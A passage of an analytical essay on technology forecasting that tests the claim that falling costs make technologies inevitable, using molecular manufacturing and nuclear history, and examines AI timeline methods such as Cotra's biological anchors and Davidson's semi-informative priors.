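4. Somebody will therefore achieve it, and a pause makes little difference in the long run.

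Barak writes that the Manhattan Project met many unexpected obstacles and needed brilliant ideas to overcome them, so he doesn't claim that progress happens by itself. He also thinks people can choose how they use a technology. For example, nothing guaranteed that only nine countries would have nuclear weapons 75 years after Hiroshima.

### Whether the cost keeps falling

Barak's main evidence is that many countries could start bomb programmes after the war at a much lower cost than the Manhattan Project's. He also says that most of the Manhattan Project's cost came from its compressed schedule. This second claim weakens the first as evidence of a falling cost, because much of the difference may be due to the rushed schedule rather than to bombs becoming cheaper to develop.

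The exponential claim has better support from the 62 technologies that Nagy and colleagues studied, since the costs of many of them fell at a fairly steady percentage rate. But people were already making those products. A goal that nobody has reached has no recorded cost, so we can't check whether its cost is falling in the same way. Even after people reach a goal, its cost can rise, as it did for French and American reactors, or fall little, if at all, as with crewed Moon landings.

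An exponential curve is also a poor description of the change from impossible to possible. In 1937 no government could have built an atomic bomb at any price, because nobody knew about fission. After Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann observed it in 1938, scientists in Germany, France, Russia, Japan, Britain and the United States independently realised that a bomb might work. Nobody could have predicted the date of that discovery by extending a cost curve.

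Barak expects AI to become much easier to build, partly because he thinks researchers will discover a way to train it with less computing. Developers now train larger models on more data, so a model of size N takes roughly N² operations to train, and one 100 times larger needs 10,000 times as much computing. He argues that each piece of data adds only a little information, and that the work of processing it shouldn't have to grow in proportion to the size of the whole model. If total work grew only in proportion to N, the larger model would need only 100 times as much computing. This is a reasonable hope, but somebody has to find the method, and the people most likely to look for it are those already trying to build better AI.

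If everyone working directly on a goal stopped, only spillover from other work would still lower its cost. The cost could even rise, as it did for Fogbank.

How fast the cost falls matters even if it never stops falling. A goal that costs $10 billion today will cost $100 million in about 21 years if its cost falls by 20% a year, but in about 90 years if it falls by 5%. Calling the goal inevitable would be equally true in both cases, but it would be of little use to a government deciding what to do this decade.

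### How many could pay, and how many would

Falling cost makes a technological goal harder to prevent mainly because more organisations can attempt it. Suppose the number of organisations with a budget above C is proportional to 1/C. A tenfold fall in cost then means that ten times as many organisations can afford the project. The table is based on the assumptions that one organisation can afford a $10 billion project, that the cost falls tenfold every decade, and that each organisation that can afford a project has a 1% chance of starting one in any given year.

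| Year | Cost | Organisations that can pay | Chance that at least one starts that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | $1 billion | 10 | 10% |
| 20 | $100 million | 100 | 63% |
| 30 | $10 million | 1,000 | More than 99.9% |

This is the best case for inevitability. Almost every organisation can be reluctant, and somebody still tries once there are enough of them.

The rule that the number of actors able to reach a goal is proportional to 1/C, where C is the cost, is an assumption that does not come from data on real budgets. If the number were proportional to 1/√C, a tenfold fall in cost would give only about three times as many able actors. An organisation also needs more than money. Iraq and Libya both funded nuclear weapons programmes, but neither built a bomb.

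The larger problem is that the last column treats each organisation's decision as independent. They often refrain for the same reason: they read the same expert assessment, obey the same treaty or see no use for the result. If there is a 50% chance that such a reason holds all of them back, the chance that anyone starts can't rise above 50%, however cheap the goal becomes.

Barak reasonably replies that AI can help with almost any goal. Organisations with very different aims might all want it, so they are less likely to all abandon it for the same reason. The argument is weaker for a technology with a single use, or one that most experts think will not work.

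### Molecular manufacturing

Supporters of molecular manufacturing made a similar argument two decades before Barak, and they gave dates and prices that we can now compare with what happened. *Molecular manufacturing* means building products with precisely chosen structures by mechanically guiding molecules into place. Nobody has built its most ambitious form, the *nanofactory*, a machine that could make large products, including more nanofactories, from simple chemicals.

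Chris Phoenix was director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a non-profit group that studied the technology's risks and benefits. In *Molecular Manufacturing: Start Planning* (FAS Public Interest Report, 2003), he wrote that the development of molecular manufacturing appeared inevitable because it would be immensely useful, especially to armed forces, and was becoming easier as chemistry, microscopes and computers improved. A successful programme might take billions of dollars and several years in 2003, but perhaps only $100 million a decade later. Many companies and countries could then afford it, and he thought it would be almost impossible to control. He had very little doubt that the technology would arrive within three decades, and thought it might take only ten years.

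Phoenix (2005), in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, divided the work into three milestones:

- Basic: a machine assembles precise molecular structures under digital control.
- Exponential: such machines build more machines of the same kind, so output can grow quickly.
- Integrated: the machines combine their tiny outputs into large products.

He wrote that the first had "almost been achieved already", because laboratories had demonstrated the principle.

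The exponential milestone matters because ordinary laboratory tools are far too slow. Phoenix considered a two-kilogram microscope that places ten carbon atoms a second. It would take about 10²⁵ seconds, or hundreds of millions of billions of years, to place its own weight in carbon. (He gives a longer time, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) A tool ten times smaller in every direction weighs a thousandth as much and can move about ten times as fast, so it produces its own weight 10,000 times sooner. A tool a million times smaller in every direction could do it in seconds or minutes, but someone would have to build that tool first.

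By 2014 the ten years had passed without a nanofactory. GiveWell's interview notes, *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), describe two routes he then thought possible. A government could run a secret programme like the Manhattan Project, developing several components at once and designing later machines before the tools to build them existed. Such a programme might take as few as ten years. Or hobbyists and academics could develop the technology gradually and in public. If a well-designed project started them off, they might be able to build precise structures about a thousandth of a millimetre across within five years, but Phoenix thought they would lack the money and coordination to build a nanofactory soon.

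In 2003 he had estimated that a successful programme might need several years, and by 2014 he estimated that even a secret state effort would need about ten. The estimates are rough and may not describe exactly the same goal, but they do not suggest that the time required had fallen. He also estimated that the world was spending only about $1 million a year on the technology, assuming no secret project existed.

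### What the money bought

Some private work was under way. One of the scientists involved joined a firm called Nanofactory Corporation in 2008, according to a biography of him in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. Canadian Bank Note Company, which prints banknotes and passports, bought the firm in 2017 and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies. Little of this work appeared in scientific journals. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) says that papers in this line of research stopped in 2011 and patent applications took their place.

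Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019) describes a C$220 million project to make atomically precise products commercially, starting with security features that counterfeiters could not copy. The government contributed C$40 million in 2019, and BetaKit reports that the company was to supply the other C$180 million. Henderson (2019) reports in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification* that the project was due to last five years. A company representative called it "a big gamble" in Ottawa Business Journal's *Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds to manufacture better bills*.

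The company's scientists describe what they can now do in a preprint by Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They put specially designed molecules on a silicon surface and hold a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule carries a pair of carbon atoms and serves as both a probe and a tool. To place one pair, the scientists:

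1. Remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, leaving two silicon atoms ready to form bonds.
2. Remove the iodine atom that caps the molecule's carbon pair.
3. Line up the molecule with the prepared site and bring the two surfaces together in tiny steps until a bond forms.
4. Pull the surfaces apart, which breaks the molecule's own bond to the carbon and leaves the pair on the chip.

By repeating this, Cowie and colleagues placed nine carbon pairs in the shape of an X. They also added a second pair to one already on the chip, making a chain of four carbon atoms that nobody had reported before on such a surface. Success rates for different steps ranged from 84% to 97%, and 327 of 351 attempts worked. The team identified the products largely by comparing microscope images with simulations. They did all the work at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

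This is an advance in controlling chemistry, but it is very far from a nanofactory. The X contains 18 carbon atoms. One of the paper's patterns needs four successful transfers in a row, which has about a 70% chance of happening at the reported rates. A structure that took 1,000 steps would almost never be built correctly, even if each step succeeded 97% of the time, unless the machine could repair its mistakes. In 2005, Phoenix cited preliminary arguments that a machine might make at most one error per billion operations.

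At the time, the company planned to spend roughly US$170 million, well above the $100 million that Phoenix had suggested might pay for a successful programme by about 2013. This is evidence that his cost forecast was much too low, although one company's budget doesn't show what the best possible project would need. His outer limit of three decades runs until 2033, so that part of the forecast hasn't failed yet.

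### Difficulty, money or impossibility

Supporters often attribute the slow progress to a lack of money. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that studied the field in 2014 and 2015, found no focused research effort, even though the American government's nanotechnology programme had a budget of more than $1.5 billion. Most nanotechnology research concerns materials and other products that have little to do with nanofactories. Phoenix says scientists working on molecular manufacturing had faced limits on their careers since the mid-1990s. Other scientists doubted it was possible, and leaders in nanotechnology feared that talk of its dangers would make the whole field lose its funding.

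But the lack of funding also needs explaining. In 2003 Phoenix thought even the first products of a nanofactory would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A funder who could earn $100 billion from a $100 million project would break even with a one in 1,000 chance of success, ignoring the time it took. Funders who had heard the argument and still didn't invest must have thought success was less likely than that, doubted the cost estimate, or expected somebody else to get most of the benefit.

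Barak notes that the United States approved the Manhattan Project largely on the basis of calculations, before anyone had demonstrated a chain reaction. Molecular manufacturing also had detailed calculations behind it, in Eric Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*. The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the subject in 2006 and, according to Open Philanthropy, identified no specific technical flaw in his work. But it concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems would become, and it recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive in a 2004 report, saying it had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible.

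The experts Open Philanthropy interviewed disagreed about why progress was slow. Drexler attributed it to a lack of consensus about whether the technology was feasible and how to develop it. The physicist Richard Jones thought the science was simply very difficult, though he accepted that ambitious projects had trouble getting funds. He estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field, whereas Phoenix had once expected the whole technology to cost less than that.

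*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical essay, argues that the laws of physics have such different effects at the nanoscale that some problems may prove impossible to overcome in practice. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two of the technology's main supporters, rejected a similar criticism from Jones. In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008), they called the problems well-known "research challenges, not showstoppers".

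The 2026 results are evidence that people can build carbon structures by mechanical positioning, but they provide almost no evidence about whether such a system could copy itself or make a large product. Nobody has seriously tried those steps, and Freitas and Merkle's *Nanofactory Roadmap*, dated 2008/2025, is still a research proposal.

The best-supported explanation is that the technology was much harder than its supporters claimed. In 2005 Phoenix thought the basic milestone was nearly complete, but specialists with a large budget were still working on it 21 years later. A shortage of money probably caused much of the delay before 2017, and widespread doubt caused much of that shortage. No one yet knows whether a nanofactory is possible.

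The spillover that Phoenix expected did arrive, and computers and microscopes improved enormously after 2003. But a project also needed new molecules, reliable reactions and years of practice with them, which other industries had little reason to supply. This weakens the argument that falling cost makes a technology inevitable.

### What people could build and have not

For weapons, Barak goes further, writing that "apparently any war-making device that can be built will be built". Several cases appear to contradict this. Nobody is known to have tested a bomb larger than the one the Soviet Union exploded in 1961, though designers could have made one. Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to. Phoenix found some hope in biotechnology, which has many potentially dangerous uses that people have not pursued.

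Some of these cases count against him more than others. His claim requires only that someone build the technology, so a country that declines to build a bomb doesn't refute it when nine others have one. Restraint by most countries still matters a great deal, since a world with nine nuclear powers is very different from one with 50, but it is evidence about how far a technology spreads rather than whether anyone builds it.

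Other cases may show only that nobody has built the technology yet. The United States abandoned a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, and for decades the weapon seemed possible but unwanted, until Russia announced in 2018 that it was developing one.

Crewed Moon landings are better evidence that an affordable goal can go unpursued for a long time. The United States could have repeated Apollo after 1972, and several other economies later became rich enough to afford a programme of that size. Nobody has landed there since, because no government wanted another landing enough to pay for it. A falling cost would eventually have changed that, but the cost hardly fell, partly because nobody was flying crewed missions to the Moon.

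A perfect counterexample would be a valuable and feasible technology that nobody ever built. It is almost impossible to identify one with certainty, because until somebody builds a technology, a sceptic can say that it isn't feasible.

Control is probably easier when a technology is expensive and has few uses. In his 2003 article, Phoenix pointed out that nuclear technology has only a few uses, such as bombs, power and cancer treatment, and that a fairly small international effort had kept control of parts of it. He expected nanofactories to be much harder to control because they would be cheap, easy to hide and useful for almost everything. AI is also useful for almost everything, and a finished model is cheap to copy, but training the most capable models still takes large data centres that are hard to hide.

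### What a delay changes

Barak concludes that pauses in AI development are unlikely to matter in the long run. They may instead create an "overhang", in which several companies or countries reach the same capability at about the same time. He suggests that without the Manhattan Project, the atomic bomb would have come several years later, and several countries would probably have built it at around the same time.

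The reply is that a pause also slows the fall in cost, because the people who stop were causing part of it. Both effects follow from the same calculation. Suppose the cost normally goes through r tenfold falls a decade, but only s during a pause, and that work then resumes at its old pace. The cost reaches any later level with a delay of

delay = length of pause × (1 − s/r)

The table applies this to the earlier illustration, in which one organisation can pay $10 billion and the cost normally falls tenfold each decade. In this case, everyone working directly on the goal stops for ten years.

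| Share of the usual fall that continues | Cost after the pause | Organisations that can pay | Delay in reaching $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $1 billion | 10 | None |
| Half | $3.2 billion | 3 | 5 years |
| None | $10 billion | 1 | 10 years |

A pause can create a large overhang only if the cost keeps falling without work from the people who paused. If the cost stops falling, the pause provides its full length in extra time and no new competitors catch up. It is therefore inconsistent to argue that a pause would both provide the full ten years and let ten rivals catch up.

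For AI, the effect of a pause depends heavily on which developers stop. If one leading developer pauses and its rivals continue, their work keeps the cost falling and the leader mostly loses its lead. If all the leading developers pause, chips may still become cheaper because other industries buy them, but training methods would improve more slowly and followers would have no new models to copy. The table doesn't cover every possibility. If skilled people left the field for good, the delay could be longer than the pause. If funding accumulated during the pause, developers might catch up quickly afterwards.

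Barak's own account of the bomb gives reasons to doubt that other countries would have built one as quickly without the Manhattan Project. The Soviet programme benefited from spying on the project and expanded after Hiroshima. Without the project, it would have had neither that help nor that reason to expand. But scientists in six countries had independently seen that a bomb was possible, so more than one of those countries would plausibly have built one eventually.

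Barak thinks it is hard to predict whether several countries reaching the technology at the same time would be better or worse than one reaching it first. In 2003 Phoenix thought a single international programme might be the safest way to develop molecular manufacturing, but by 2014 he preferred the gradual public route, because a country with a large lead might gain a decisive military advantage, and its rivals might attack to prevent that.

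Even a delay that doesn't change the final outcome can be valuable if people use the time. In 2003 Phoenix thought that designing, funding and setting up an international body to manage molecular manufacturing might take more than a decade. The technology still didn't exist two decades later, so there would have been time. But when Open Philanthropy looked at the field around 2015, it heard that little academic work on the ethics and law of nanotechnology dealt with molecular manufacturing. Few people prepare for a technology they don't expect to arrive, so an accidental delay is less useful than one people plan with a use in mind.

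## Turning a falling requirement into a date

The crossing date is when a funder can first afford the goal. To estimate it, a forecaster needs to know how far apart the requirement and the budget are today, how fast the requirement is falling and how fast the budget is growing.

### The crossing-date formula

Suppose a goal costs C today and this requirement halves every h years, while the budget is B today and doubles every g years. After t years:

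requirement = C × 2^(−t/h)

budget = B × 2^(t/g)

These are equal when C/B = 2^(t/h + t/g). Taking logarithms to base 2 and solving for t gives

t = log₂(C/B) / (1/h + 1/g)

The estimated number of years until the budget meets the requirement is the number of doublings between them divided by the number of doublings by which the gap closes each year. Open Philanthropy reasons the same way about the speed of AI progress, treating time as roughly distance divided by average speed.

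A thousandfold gap between the requirement and the budget is about ten doublings. If the requirement halves every two years and the budget doubles every four, the gap closes by three quarters of a doubling a year, so the budget will meet the requirement in about 13 years. If the requirement halves every five years and the budget doubles every ten, it will take about 33 years.

If the goal costs ten times as much as the forecaster thought, the error adds 3.3 doublings to the gap and delays the crossing by about 4.4 years in the faster field and 11 years in the slower one. The date is therefore less sensitive to the starting estimate when the cost falls faster.

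The formula gives the date when someone could afford to start. The project still takes time, and the people with the money may not want to spend it on this goal.

### When the rate is uncertain

A mistake about the rate does more damage when the goal is far away. This table assumes that the budget doubles every four years and shows how long the crossing takes for different gaps and rates:

| Gap today | Requirement halves every year | Every 2 years | Every 4 years |
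|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3 years | 4 years | 7 years |
| 1,000-fold | 8 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 16 years | 27 years | 40 years |

The fastest and slowest rates give dates four years apart for a tenfold gap and 24 years apart for a millionfold gap. A forecaster considering a distant goal should therefore spend more time on the rate than on the starting cost, even if the starting cost is easier to argue about.

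Uncertainty about the rate also makes late dates more likely than an average rate would suggest. If the requirement is equally likely to halve every year or every four years, a thousandfold gap takes about 10 or 40 years to close, or 25 on average. Calculating the date from the average of the two speeds gives only 16 years. If there is any chance that progress stops completely, the average wait is infinite, so a median and a range are more useful.

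Rates can also change. In the 13-year example, the crossing would take about 16 years if the budget stopped growing after eight years. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes an extreme case of assuming that a trend will continue. In the early twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

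### Biological anchors

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy announced the best-known forecast of this kind. She estimated when someone could afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the industrial revolution. This goal is less precise than a fixed one because it has no test that everyone would accept.

Cotra measured the requirement in computer operations. GPT-3, the most advanced AI model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Nobody knew how many operations a transformative model would need, so Cotra estimated the number from several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

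The main anchors started from the amount of computation in a human brain. Cotra used this to set the size of the model and then estimated how much training a model of that size would need:

training computation = operations per second of thought × seconds per example × number of examples

The number of seconds per example was especially uncertain. A model that can learn from short tasks might need about a second for each, while one that must practise long projects might need weeks or years. Another anchor used the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”*, Cotra divided 90% of her confidence among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all much too low.

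She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years, and the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years. If both halve every two and a half years, the cost in dollars halves every 15 months. For the budget, she extended a trend in how much a developer would spend on the largest training run. Her median date was about 2050.

### Objections to the anchors

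*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that estimates like these work only when each part is roughly right. If a calculation multiplies five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of about five. In the faster example above, this would move the date by about three years. If all five errors go in the same direction, the answer is wrong by a factor of 32 and the date by nearly seven years. If one guess has no basis in reality, the result is unreliable even if the other four are accurate.

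Averaging several anchors doesn't solve this problem if the same method produced them all. The essay cites the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one barely changes the date. This is a good answer for readers who already trust that anchor, but it gives others little reason to do so.

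Another objection concerns the starting date. Cotra estimated how much less efficient AI methods were in 2020 than the brain, partly from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment that Alexander highlights in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph argues that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

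This is a serious problem for a method that depends on the requirement falling over time. If algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, it falls 256-fold in 20 years. If a forecaster used the same starting estimate in 2000 and 2020, even the best choice would have been 16 times too low in 2000 and 16 times too high in 2020.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky also distrusted the anchors, and he expected people to find a completely new method if the existing one would take until the 2050s. A goal requires only what its least demanding workable route requires, so an accurate forecast for one route can be too late for the goal. Suppose existing methods have a 50% chance of succeeding by 2050, and other methods have an independent 30% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65%.

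The routes may also become cheaper at different rates. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* raises the possibility that the evolution anchor's cost would fall more slowly than the others', because repeating evolution requires simulating an environment as well as training a model. Training data may also be a limit. One reader of Cotra's work pointed out that her median model needed 22 trillion pieces of training data, while an outside estimate put available public text at about 3.2 trillion tokens. Models can also learn from other kinds of data, however.

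Some conclusions depend less on the details. The blog Cold Takes notes that if computing continued to grow at the rates in the report, even a requirement as high as the report's very high estimates would probably become affordable this century. That helps someone decide whether to take the possibility seriously, but the date is too imprecise to plan around.

### What Cotra changed in 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

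Her most important reason was that she had chosen a less demanding goal. She had originally imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, since the resulting AI systems could then speed up the rest. She also thought such a model could learn mainly from short tasks. Part of the change in her date came from changing the goal, so comparing only the two medians overstates how much she changed her mind about when the original goal would be met.

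She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computing a dollar bought in 2020. At 0.8 halvings a year, correcting this makes the date about four years earlier, or less if the budget is also growing.

### How the inputs have fared

Nobody has yet built AI that clearly meets Cotra's definition, so we can't judge her predicted date, but we can check some of the inputs. Astral Codex Ten finds that her forecasts of spending and computing prices were fairly close. The largest error was in algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year. The review uses a later estimate of 200% a year, which means tripling annually, though estimates of this rate vary widely.

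Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. The computation needed to match the 2012 model fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because researchers could work directly on that test, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI. Her argument was reasonable, but it moved her assumed rate further from the later estimate, which was much faster than even the study's rate of about 1.7-fold a year.

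*Effective computing* combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms. Astral Codex Ten says earlier forecasts expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, compared with a later estimate of 10.7-fold. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) gives 2.5-fold and about 12-fold for a related model by Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy. Astral Codex Ten describes the distance to be crossed as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. The formula then gives these times from 2020, if each rate stayed constant:

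| Growth in effective computing | Years to close the gap | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year (earlier forecast, Crox) | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold a year (earlier forecast, Astral Codex Ten) | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold a year (later estimate, Astral Codex Ten) | 12 | 2032 |
| 12-fold a year (later estimate, Crox) | 11 | 2031 |

Crox describes growth of 12-fold instead of 2.5-fold as "5 times faster", but the wait is only about 2.7 times shorter because it depends on the logarithm of the growth factor.

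Crox also shows how the starting requirement and the rate interact. Davidson's model originally predicted that AI would be able to automate the whole economy in about 2040. Faster growth alone moved the date to late 2034. Crox then lowered the requirement about 5,000-fold, based on a rough judgement that 2024 AI systems could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. Lowering the requirement therefore brought the date forward by about eight years at the old growth rates but only about six at the new ones, as expected from the crossing-date formula.

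These later dates are also unconfirmed. Crox says the 2.5% figure is hard to support with data, and he assumes growth will slow because developers would otherwise soon have to spend close to $1 trillion. Allowing for a range of assumptions, his central estimate is 2027 to 2028 and his mean is 2030.

Cotra could have allowed for a large error in the growth of effective computing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised her report for using single values instead of ranges for important rates. If effective computing could plausibly grow twofold or tenfold a year, the table above suggests that the forecast should cover several decades. But according to Astral Codex Ten, the report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now considered typical.

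A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure also influenced the result, and that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have changed other inputs to keep the date sounding reasonable. Alexander doubts this because Cotra had so little data on algorithms to choose from. The commenter replies that her 2022 update changed several other inputs, so she did have choices. We can't settle this from the report, but forecasters can reduce such suspicion by writing down their inputs before they calculate the date.

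### Counting failed attempts

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) instead asks what someone should believe about artificial general intelligence (AGI) if they know how much effort people have made and that nobody has succeeded, but not how close anyone is. By AGI he means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost.

He starts with a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at first that every possible chance is equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). AI research began in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 failures. The rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% for the 16 years to 2036.

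The problem is that Laplace's rule would also have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year. Davidson therefore chooses a lower chance for the first trial, 1/X, based on how long other ambitious technologies took. In his preferred version, the chance of success within the next m trials after n failures is

m / (X + n + m − 1)

With X = 300, the chance by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%. Before any failures, the chance for a 16-year period would have been 16/315, or about 5%, so the 64 years of failure lower it by only about one percentage point. The choice of X matters much more. Davidson considers values from 100 to 1,000 reasonable, which give chances of about 9% to 1.5%.

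Besides a year, Davidson also defines a trial as a percentage increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or in the computing used for the largest AI systems. These definitions give central estimates of 8% and 15%, respectively, for the probability by 2036, because both inputs were growing quickly and would supply many trials by then. Combining the versions, he estimates about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. Epoch AI lists his median date as later than 2100, compared with 2052 for Cotra's model.

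Assuming the same chance of success every year can produce badly wrong forecasts for a maturing field. In the 13-year example above, success is impossible at first and becomes likely once the budget reaches the requirement. Laplace's rule lowers its estimate of the chance after every failure, so the estimate is lowest just before success becomes likely.

Genome sequencing is a real example of this problem. The estimated cost of a genome first fell below $1,000 in 2019. Someone who counted each year from 2001 to 2018 as a failed trial would have put the chance of this happening in 2019 at 1 in 20. Anyone who looked at the costs would have seen that they had been only slightly above $1,000 for several years.

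Using computing as the trial partly solves this, because a year in which computing grows tenfold counts for more than one in which it doubles. Cotra made a similar point in 2022, when a reader asked why her yearly chance of transformative AI fell sharply after 2040. She replied that the chance rises while developers are quickly increasing their spending, and that they can't do so indefinitely.

Davidson argues that the trials are a way to produce a range of beliefs about how much total effort AGI will need, so they don't have to be literally independent. He finds that his choice of inputs affects the answer more than the exact shape of that range. This is a fair defence of a starting estimate that deliberately ignores evidence of progress, but a weaker defence of continuing to use the estimate after better evidence arrives. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*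 calls the method useless because no event in AI research was clearly a "first trial".

The method makes the most sense when nobody can measure how far a field is from its goal. This was true of the atomic bomb before anyone discovered fission, and it is largely true of a nanofactory today. For a goal with a known technique and a recorded cost, the crossing-date formula uses better information.

### How much effort the forecast assumes

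Both methods depend on how much effort people will make. More spending raises the budget and can also make the requirement fall faster, while a pause can slow both changes. A date is therefore incomplete without a stated level of effort.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made its 2026 forecasts conditional on AI progress going as fast as feasible. If governments or companies slow AI development and the predicted systems arrive late, the forecasts won't necessarily have been wrong. To get an overall probability, readers have to add their own estimate of how likely a slowdown is. Suppose a result has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 without a slowdown and a 15% chance with one, and the chance of no slowdown is 60%. The overall chance is then 36%.

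OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but its target doesn't include a probability of success. The target is evidence about effort, because a company with a deadline will probably spend more on reaching it. Treating it as the company's median forecast would be a mistake, since organisations often set ambitious targets to motivate people or attract investment.

Cotra's report left out events that might halt normal AI research. A reader of her 2022 update objected that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, a forecast that ignored it would have missed one of the most important influences on the date. The reader accepted that such a forecast isn't misleading if it states the condition clearly, but people who quote it often repeat only the year.

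A forecast can also change the amount of effort that goes into reaching the goal, which the forecast had to assume. Fisher and Severini argue that believing AI will transform society creates pressure to develop it first. A widely believed early date could therefore attract money and bring the actual date forward, or it could persuade governments to slow development.

### Choosing the right cases to compare

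Forecasters often check a date against the history of similar technologies, called a *reference class*. The comparison can mislead if the earlier cases involved a different level of effort. The Manhattan Project was a crash programme, while contact lenses developed gradually. A German ophthalmologist fitted glass lenses in 1888, plastic ones followed in 1939, and smaller lenses that people could wear for up to 16 hours appeared in 1949. A forecast based on the Manhattan Project would be decades too early for a technology that develops as gradually as contact lenses did, and one based on contact lenses could be much too late for a crash programme.

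Counting only successes also makes goals look quicker and more certain to be reached. Hymans's list of serious nuclear weapons programmes has ten successes among 17 countries. A broader list of 34 countries, which includes half-hearted efforts such as Switzerland's, has only nine successes. Those nine took 14 years on average. Nineteen others gave up or failed after an average of 20 years, and the history of the remaining six is uncertain.

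The countries that built a bomb took about 14 years. But the 28 countries with clear histories, including those that failed, spent about 500 years on their programmes in total, or about 56 years for each success. That figure is too pessimistic for a determined government, because many of the countries never tried very hard. A forecaster has to decide which kind of attempt to predict before choosing which countries to count.

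A third mistake is to confuse the first achievement with wide availability. Several familiar technologies had long gaps between the two:

| Technology | Early demonstration | Early practical use | Later mass-market product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 1952, spoken digits | 1996, continuous speech | 2011, Apple's Siri |
| Machine translation | 1954, a few dozen chosen sentences | 1977, Canadian weather forecasts | 2016, Google Translate with neural networks |
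| Handheld phones | 1973, a phone weighing 1 kg | 1983, first sales in the United States | 1992, a mass-produced Nokia phone |
| Text recognition | 1974, almost any typeface | 1980s, passport scanners | 2008, Adobe Acrobat |

The team behind the 1954 translation demonstration thought the problem might be solved within three to five years. Its system had a vocabulary of only 250 words, which made the task much easier than translating ordinary text. The later products in the table also perform much better than the early demonstrations, so the gaps reflect higher standards as well as lower costs.

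Even if the required performance stays the same, a goal becomes widely available later than it is first achieved, because most organizations have smaller budgets than the first to achieve it. Suppose a government can spend 1,000 times as much as a small company. If the cost halves every two years and both budgets double every four, the company can afford the goal about 13 years after the government can.
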